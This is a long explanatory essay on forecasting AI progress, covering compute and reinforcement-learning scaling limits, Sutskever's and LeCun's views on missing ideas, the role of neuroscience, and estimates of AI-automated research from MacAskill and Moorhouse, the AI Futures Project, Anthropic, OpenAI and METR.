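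Nesov's scenario assumes that reinforcement learning fails at scale and that AI does not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. He says only that he can't rule this out, and he doesn't treat the whole scenario as a prediction. Revenue growth since then is evidence against the second assumption. In the discussion, he estimated that a product mildly useful to everyone would bring in around $100 billion a year. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. At those rates, both companies would soon pass $100 billion. That would make a $140 billion system much easier to pay for, though $770 billion would still be several years' revenue at that level.

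### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Compute could also produce less progress even if developers kept adding it at the same rate. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares more reinforcement learning before release with more inference compute when people use the model, the two methods behind most recent gains in reasoning.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, so matching the effect of 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement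 learning compute. The training of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fits the same pattern. Across the two models, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew by a factor of 10,000.

Developers accepted these poor returns because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, using ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, using ten times as much makes the whole training process 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought other developers were probably not far behind. He expected that developers could scale up reinforcement learning another 10 or 100 times before the cheap gains ended.

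Each GPT model used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Ord also estimates that matching one of these steps would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute or about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Such an increase in reinforcement learning is impossible for the foreseeable future. The increase in inference would be a recurring expense, because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord doubts that most customers would pay 100 times as much for each query, though some business customers might, because longer tasks are worth more.

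In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, he said he expected appreciable slowing to start in 2027 rather than 2026. He thought developers could still scale up reinforcement learning cheaply for a while and would also have a lot of new compute. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore not evidence against his forecast.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both halves of the argument. The cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling very roughly 5× to 10× a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at about a third of the cost. This fall may be partly misleading, because developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and the imitators tend to do better on benchmarks than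 on other work. Cheaper inference also helps most with abilities that some model already has. The first model to manage a harder task may still be very expensive to run.

Epoch AI's reply on reinforcement learning is a stronger objection. It says Ord reads his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, which is partly unfair, since Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative figures. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small share of the cost. In one experiment, at much smaller scale than o1, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older one. An improvement of that size in large models would raise the returns to reinforcement learning to those Ord found for inference.

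### Moving compute into training and finding better methods

Edelman and Ho estimate that a developer could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of its compute. A March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute, so there was still some room to raise that share. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one version of their forecast that final runs take a tenth of research compute. Starting from that share, if training compute grows 5× a year and research compute as a whole grows 3×, training would use all of it after about four and a half years, and experiments would run short of compute well before then.

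In the Whitfill model, shifting compute from experiments to training makes little difference if the developer already divides its compute so that both bring equal returns. If training starts with too small a share, the shift gives a real but temporary boost.

Longer training runs can also delay the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute has grown 4.8× a year, and that without longer runs it would have grown 3.2×. If runs kept lengthening until they lasted a year, growth would fall to the lower rate around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. If frontier runs have already settled at about two months, the drop has already happened, though outsiders can't check this.

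Better algorithms could also offset slower compute growth. Even the compute-only equation predicts that algorithms would keep improving if experiment compute stopped growing, though at a falling percentage rate, because A^β would rise by the same amount each year.

It is uncertain how soon the fall would become noticeable. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth with a half-life of months. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because they would learn to use what they had more efficiently. If that guess is right, a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would not clearly slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

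A method that learned from far less data would help more, because it would also ease the shortage of text. People learn language from a tiny fraction of the data used to train a language model, so Nesov thinks such methods must exist, but he sees no reason to expect researchers to find one by 2027 or even 2035.

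## The view that new ideas are needed, and what neuroscience and psychology have supplied

A person can learn to program from a few textbooks and some practice, while a language model needs trillions of tokens of text. People who think new ideas are needed consider this difference more important than any delay in building data centres. They accept that more chips will raise benchmark scores but deny that current methods, at any scale developers can afford, will produce a system that learns and acts as well as a person.

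The best-known advocates of this view, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, disagree about what is missing. Both helped invent the methods they now consider insufficient, and each has founded a company to develop an alternative, so each has a financial interest in being right.

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Sutskever worked on AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, and on GPT-3. He left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, when people tried many ideas on small computers. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies mostly enlarged one recipe, pre-training. They liked it because a bigger run reliably gave a better model, while money spent on research might give nothing. Sutskever thinks the age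 of scaling is over, because text is finite and he doubts that 100 times more scale would transform what models can do. In his view, developers are back in an age of research, with much bigger computers.

Compute was already growing before 2020, as Patel pointed out, and important new methods arrived afterwards, including the training that produced o1. The labels are therefore more accurate as a description of what companies were willing to pay for.

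Sutskever's main argument concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He finds it strange that a model can pass very hard tests, yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when told about the second. One explanation he offers is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. Another is that developers choose training problems that resemble the benchmarks because they want good scores on release. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and says that a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

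One objection is that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution has already given them most of what they need. Sutskever accepts part of this objection and answers as follows.

1. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. Evolution may have supplied most of that skill.
2. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.
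3. People still learn both from far fewer examples than models need, and more reliably.
4. People therefore probably have a better general method of learning, and a machine could have one too.

The last step is the weakest. Evolution may have given people abilities that they reuse in mathematics and programming, such as language and spatial reasoning. Sutskever also concedes that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If so, learning the way a person does would take a great deal of compute, and forecasters who rely on inputs would be partly right.

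Sutskever does not say what the missing method is, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, but he does discuss value functions. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and the grade then applies to every step. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions serve this purpose in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and remained articulate, but took hours to choose his socks. Still, he thinks a value function would only speed up what reinforcement learning can already do, so it cannot be the whole answer.

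He wants to build a system that learns on the job, like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can train as a programmer or a doctor. He expects one in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. In the meantime, he thinks current methods will keep improving for a while and then level off.

### Whether ideas or compute are scarcer

Sutskever says there are now more companies than ideas. He points out that AlexNet ran on two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. If the next breakthrough needs similarly little computing power, a laboratory could find it without the world's largest data centre.

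Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design because it kept working at larger and larger scales, not because of small experiments. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas and little compute might not know which of them would also work at those scales. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others, because it spent nothing on serving customers.

Eight months later Nvidia (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of chips that would raise SSI's compute tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". This fits his conversation with Patel, in which he agreed that building the best system takes more compute than proving an idea. It also means that a new idea, if SSI has one, will add to the demand for chips, so forecasters who expect a breakthrough have no reason to expect compute to stop mattering.

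Outsiders cannot yet judge the idea. SSI had released no notable models or papers by July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes Sutskever as saying that the research concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Nvidia saw some of the research before investing, but it also gains a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

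Investors have backed many such bets. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 research-first laboratories that started within two years and together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code.

Having 29 laboratories improves the odds more if their approaches differ. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance per year of finding the missing idea. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 25%, and doubling the number of laboratories raises it to 44%. If they are all trying the same thing, the probability stays at 1% however many there are. This difference explains why Sutskever, when asked about making many copies of himself, said that people who think differently would be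 worth more.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. He accepts that language models are useful and have a market, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. But he claims that a system trained to predict the next token does not come to understand the world, and so cannot reach human-level intelligence however large it is.

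At a lecture in April 2026, which Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes, he explained what he would build instead. A world model takes the present state of the world and an action one might take, and predicts the state that would follow. In symbols,

s′ = f(s, a)

where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. With such a model, a system can plan. It tries out several sequences of actions in its imagination, compares the predicted results with its goal and carries out the best one. LeCun thinks almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, which he considers a bad and possibly dangerous way to act.

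As evidence, he points out that no robot can match a ten-year-old's skill with physical tasks, and that no car can drive itself everywhere without help, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he repeated these examples in October 2026.

He also says, in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the largest language model, mostly through vision, or through touch if the child is blind. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures. A large model might train on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in four years and, if vision supplies 2 megabytes per second, takes in roughly 100 terabytes.

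The comparison depends on how much of the visual data reaching the eye is useful for learning. By LeCun's figures, one second of vision equals more than 600,000 tokens. Epoch AI guessed 22 tokens per second when it estimated how far video could relieve the shortage of text. At that rate, four years of seeing would be worth about 1.3 billion tokens, or about 1/16,000 of the model's training text. Successive moments look much alike, so counting bytes surely overstates the information, though nobody knows by how much.

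LeCun and Sutskever disagree about how much data children learn from. LeCun says vision is so rich that children learn from about as much data as a language model. If he is right, developers should train on a different kind of data. Sutskever believes children learn from a tiny fraction of that amount. If so, vision carries much less information than LeCun says, and developers need a better learning method. Both could be partly right.

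### How a joint-embedding model works

LeCun's proposed architecture is JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he presented it in Paris in September 2026 as a more complete route to machines that understand the world. An ordinary video model might try to predict every pixel of the next frame, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. Most of that detail is unpredictable and useless. A JEPA predicts a summary of the next frame instead. It learns by reducing the error

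‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the present frame, y the next one, a an action (if there is one), E a network that turns a frame into a list of numbers, and P a network that predicts the next list. Because E learns too, it can drop whatever P cannot predict. The danger is that E drops everything. If it produced the same numbers for every frame, the error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. Much of the work on these models goes into preventing this.

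The strongest published demonstration is probably Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, which LeCun co-wrote. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of video from a robot arm. It could then plan movements for robot arms to pick up and put down objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This is evidence that the method supports planning with little robot data. But the model is far from having a ten-year-old's abilities, and its training video runs over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

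LeCun is cautious about dates. He said in April that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path, but would not yet have reached the goal. He added that in 70 years of AI the problem had always proved harder than people thought.

### The progress of 2026

Models improved quickly in the year after Sutskever's interview. METR's November update found rapid gains on longer tasks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept releasing new models. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not, which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years.

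These gains show that scores kept rising, which neither man had denied. Sutskever's complaint was that models do much better on tests than at work, and part of METR's update supports him, since the same models failed to design useful new evaluations. But he also said in 2025 that economic impact was dramatically behind test results, and that gap has probably narrowed, given how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown since.

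Revenue can't show whether new ideas are needed, because Sutskever said companies might earn enormous sums even after their methods stall. He also expected no transformation from a hundredfold increase in scale, which is easier to test. If training compute grows 5× a year, that increase takes about three years, so the models of late 2028 should show whether he was right. Algorithms will also have improved by then, which will make the result harder to interpret.

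LeCun now explains progress in coding and mathematics by saying that both involve predictable sequences. This would be more convincing if he could say in advance which tasks are predictable, because otherwise a critic can call any task predictable once AI succeeds at it. Physical tasks are a better test of his view, but even they may not settle the dispute. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on web text and images and training it to output robot movements as tokens. If a later version could tidy a house, LeCun would have lost the argument about token prediction, unless it also needed a learned world model, in which case both sides could claim some support.

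LeCun's test therefore involves robots. For Sutskever, the most telling result would be a model that learned an unfamiliar job from a colleague's explanations and a few examples, without developers designing training specifically for that job.

### Neuroscientists and psychologists as extra researchers

People who expect the missing idea to come from studying the brain often mention that neuroscientists and psychologists are moving into AI. Forecasters could count these newcomers as additional research effort, or they could expect them to bring ideas that computer scientists lack.

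The counts of AI workers given earlier do not help much in estimating the size of this group, because they are based on people's jobs or output, not their training. A neuroscientist who now trains language models is counted the same way as a computer scientist who does, while one who uses language models to study the brain may not be counted as an AI developer at all. The best-known people to move into AI from these fields did so long before 2020. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, both took first degrees in psychology. Their careers show that people with this training can matter enormously to AI, but not that more of them are entering the field now.

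In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis and three colleagues argued that the brain can inspire new algorithms and validate existing ones. If researchers find that the brain uses a method engineers already have, that is a reason to think the method belongs in a general intelligence and to keep working on it when early results disappoint.

Anthony Zador and many co-authors went further in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022; journal version 2023). They called neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI and asked for investment in NeuroAI, research that joins the two fields. They proposed the embodied Turing test as a goal for this research. An artificial animal passes if it deals with its surroundings as skilfully as the living one. Instead of language and games, the test covers abilities that animals have inherited from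 over 500 million years of evolution, so the paper's view of what current AI lacks is close to LeCun's.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that closer ties between neuroscience and AI could make algorithms more efficient and more broadly capable, but they write that the two fields have been only loosely connected in the past few years. If they are right about the loose connection, the rapid progress since 2020 owed little to new findings about the brain.

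### What four methods owe to brain science

Convolutional networks are the clearest example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others responded to the same edge even when it moved a little. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980 in a network with alternating layers of the two kinds of cell. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. Their training method, backpropagation, came from mathematics rather than from observing brains. It calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts the connection accordingly.

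In reinforcement learning, psychology came first and neuroscience came later. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to how surprised they are. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in full in 1988. After each step, the learner computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward it has just received, V the value function, s and s′ the situations before and after the step, and γ a number just below one that discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate for s. By 1992 Gerald Tesauro had used this method to build a strong backgammon program.

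Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague then reported in 1997 that dopamine cells in monkeys behave like δ. At first the cells fired when the monkey got juice. Once a signal reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and their activity dipped if the juice didn't come. The finding is a good example of what Hassabis and his colleagues call validation, because it gave engineers more confidence in an algorithm they already had. Researchers at DeepMind and Harvard added another example in 2020, when they found signs in the dopamine cells of mice of a newer algorithm that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average.

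Experience replay has a mixed origin. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, because successive moments in a game are nearly identical and a network that learns from them in order tends to learn poorly. Without replay, the program's score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to 10. The developers reasonably called the method biologically inspired, since Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had found in 1994 that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while the rat explored did so again while it slept. But Long-Ji Lin had already introduced experience replay for learning programs in 1992, to get more use out of each experience. Neuroscience may have contributed by encouraging DeepMind to try the technique, but the technique did not depend on the research in rats.

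Attention, the central operation of the Transformer, draws the least on neuroscience and psychology. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were trying to improve machine translation. Earlier systems compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. Their system could refer back to every word of the original, weighting each according to the word it was about to write. Despite its name, this operation differs from human attention. People attend to a few things at a time because their capacity is limited, whereas a standard Transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones. Hassabis and his colleagues cite a better example, image models that process one part of a picture after another, but today's language models do not descend from those.

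Brain science therefore contributed most before 1990, and its contributions were general. In three of the four cases, engineers also needed something that nobody had found in a brain. This record is much weaker than "essential driver" suggests. However, four famous cases are a small sample, and they leave out the artificial neuron, which Sutskever names as a direct and successful borrowing.

### The Bitter Lesson

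Sutton gave the best-known argument against copying human thinking in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He found that over 70 years of AI, general methods that use more computation had won in the end by a large margin. In chess, many researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Building in human knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress later levelled off, and methods based on search or learning did better as computers got cheaper.

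Convolutional networks are a good test because they build in two assumptions from the visual cortex, that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In 2020, researchers at Google cut images into patches and gave them to a Transformer, which makes far weaker assumptions. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on up to 300 million. The borrowed structure had substituted for data, and its advantage disappeared once there was enough data.

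That result supports Sutton's view where data are plentiful. It also suggests that ideas from the brain might still help where data are scarce, because assumptions that save data are more useful there. Developers are running short of text, and robots have very little data to begin with.

"The Bitter Lesson" is a weaker objection to Sutskever and LeCun than people often suppose, because Sutton opposed building in human knowledge, not finding better ways to learn, such as temporal-difference learning. He has since criticised language models for learning from what people wrote instead of from their own experience. Sutskever tries to separate the brain's fundamental features from its incidental ones. He would copy the neuron, because the brain has so many of them, and ignore the folds. But nobody has a reliable way to tell the two kinds of feature apart beforehand. Sutskever relies on a sense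 of beauty and simplicity, which he values partly because it sustains him when experiments go against him, but the same confidence could keep a researcher working on a wrong idea for years.

### What psychologists do with language models

Much current work by psychologists is about AI. In a 2023 paper, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on a series of classic psychology experiments. It matched or beat people on many written problems and on a gambling task, but small changes to the wording could cause serious errors, and it failed at reasoning about causes. Such tests reveal mistakes to developers that an ordinary benchmark would miss, but they do not show how to fix those mistakes.

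Binz, Schulz and a large group of colleagues then built Centaur, a model of human behaviour published in 2025, by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur was better than specialised psychological models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It could also predict choices when the researchers changed a task's structure or the story around it.

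Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to give a fixed answer, and Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the choices without needing to understand the task. Centaur may still be useful for predicting behaviour in experiments like those it was trained on. Neither side claims that Centaur makes AI systems more capable.

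Neuroscientists also use AI models as theories of the brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that a good model of the brain should match behaviour and also have internal activity that differs from a person's no more than one person's differs from another's. They do not claim that a more brainlike model will be more capable, and they say that the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence.

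Psychology may be more directly useful to people who study what happens inside trained networks. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues applied global workspace theory to this research. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s to explain consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes run side by side in the brain, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. Researchers applying this idea to a language model would look for information that many parts of the network can use at once. This kind of understanding could help developers find faults, but it is still some way from a new training method.

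Someone who counted all these people as research effort would therefore overstate the labour going into more capable AI.

### The place of this influx in forecasts

None of the forecasts described so far treats neuroscientists or psychologists as a separate category. They either leave researchers out or group all improvements in method together, regardless of who makes them.

For ordinary improvements, this is reasonable. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve nearly threefold a year, and that figure already includes whatever brain science contributed to language models between 2012 and 2023. A forecaster who added further progress to account for neuroscientists would count their past contribution twice, unless they were now joining AI faster than other researchers or achieving more when they did.

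That rate would not account for a breakthrough of the kind Sutskever expects, because effective compute does not measure abilities that no amount of compute has yet produced. A forecaster who takes his view seriously would have to add a probability of discovery for each year, and his own range of 5 to 20 years shows how rough any such estimate would be.

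## The view that AI systems will supply the research effort

OpenAI and Anthropic each employ a few thousand people, and neither can keep doubling its technical staff for long. People who expect AI systems to supply the research effort think this limit will soon stop mattering, because once a model can do a researcher's work, a company can run as many copies as its chips can support. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, with AI systems making up most of it.

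### How MacAskill and Moorhouse reach 25× a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how fast such a workforce could grow. They define AI research effort as all the useful thinking that AI systems contribute to research while running. They measure it by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to contribute as much.

They multiply two growth rates because the number of AI researchers depends on a division:

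N = K / k

Here N is the number of AI researchers, K is the available inference compute, and k is the compute needed to run one researcher. If K grows 2.5× in a year while k falls to a tenth of its value, N grows 25×.

The 2.5× comes mainly from the growth in Nvidia chips, assuming the share used for inference stays constant. The tenfold fall in k is based partly on effective training compute, which grows more than 10× a year (4.5× from compute and 3× from algorithms). MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers could use a tenfold gain to make a model of the same ability ten times cheaper to run. Prices seem to confirm this, since OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

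Both supports are weaker than they look. According to a footnote in the paper, halving the cost of running a language model takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. By that rule, a tenfold gain cuts running costs by a factor of only about 3.2, so AI research effort grows about 8× a year. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, and the 2.5× figure already includes some of that improvement.

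Other omissions make the 25× estimate too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out post-training, which Anthropic informally estimates adds another 3× a year. Including it would raise the total to 75×. They also assume developers use every gain to run more copies, though fewer, smarter ones might achieve more.

The number of human researchers in all fields grows at most 4% a year. The paper describes AI research effort as growing 600 times faster, based on annual increases of 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling time, the gap is about 80-fold, with AI effort doubling every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years. The gap is narrower still for AI research alone, since research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown 23% a year.

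### Before and after AI matches human researchers

The same growth rate in AI research effort has very different effects on total effort depending on how much AI already contributes. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort and AI systems supply 0.2.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human effort, growing 4% a year | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 |
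| AI effort, growing 25× a year | 0.2 | 5 | 125 | 3,125 |
| Total | 100.2 | 109 | 233 | 3,237 |
| Growth over the year | | 1.09× | 2.1× | 14× |

In the first year, hardly anyone would notice the AI systems. Just before the end of the second, they would reach parity, contributing as much as all human researchers. After that, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI effort. If AI effort grew 8× a year instead of 25×, parity would take three years, so the footnote's correction delays the result but doesn't change it much.

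The starting value of 0.2 matters more, but nobody knows the true value. Adding the two rows also assumes that AI effort can replace human effort. If models can't do some necessary part of a researcher's job, running more of them doesn't help with that part. The 25× figure therefore describes growth once AI systems can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, and it doesn't predict when that will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge from benchmark trends that parity will probably come within two decades and could come well within one.

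In their conservative scenario for the decade after parity, training compute has stopped growing, algorithms improve 2.5× a year and inference compute doubles every year. AI research effort then grows 5× a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, research effort keeps growing 25× a year.

Extra research effort brings diminishing returns, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easiest discoveries first. The paper models both effects with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithms, but applies it to technology as a whole and replaces experiment compute with research effort. With λ (the return to extra effort) at 0.75 and β (how quickly ideas become harder to find) at 2.4, effort must immediately rise 21.5-fold and then grow 40% a year for technology to advance ten times as fast. That is roughly a 620-fold increase over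 ten years, far less than even the conservative scenario provides.

This conclusion depends on the form of the equation. The economist Phil Trammell, credited in another of the paper's footnotes, pointed out that researchers may run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for one experiment after another. If progress rises with the logarithm of effort, ten million times the effort brings only slightly more than a tenfold speed-up, even before discoveries get harder.

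### How the AI Futures Project turns coding speed into dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when AI research will be automated. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) bases its forecast largely on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

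A simple version of the forecast uses three of Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates: uplift was 2×, uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20×. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

Current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04× and 1.2×, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4× in April. The same calculation gives a date of about May 2029 if uplift was 1.2× in August, and about September 2027 if it was 4×.

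The full model adds a feedback loop.

1. Compute and research labour improve algorithms, which raises effective compute.
2. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August the model put the index at 161, rising 15 points a year.
3. More capable models do more of the coding, so uplift rises.
4. Uplift adds to research labour, and algorithms improve faster.

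The model also includes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Taste matters most after coding is automated, when choosing experiments becomes a larger part of the remaining work.

The forecasters can also estimate the capability needed for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons or from revenue. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue at the leading developer had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge they may have favoured values that fitted their existing views.

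| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median date for an Automated Coder | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. They have also changed a good deal. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

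### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise it, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than 26%, because the tasks it leads may matter less to the next model than the tasks it can't do.

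OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't measure what researchers gain from using the agents.

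Neither company's measure shows how much faster AI improves as a result. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy does address this. It is met if AI progresses at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of this kind, but in early November it stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

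### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A few days later, METR published the most detailed outside evidence so far. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×.

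The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

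Outsiders could not easily see this acceleration, because much of it appears only in models Anthropic has not released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change of pace. He recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year.

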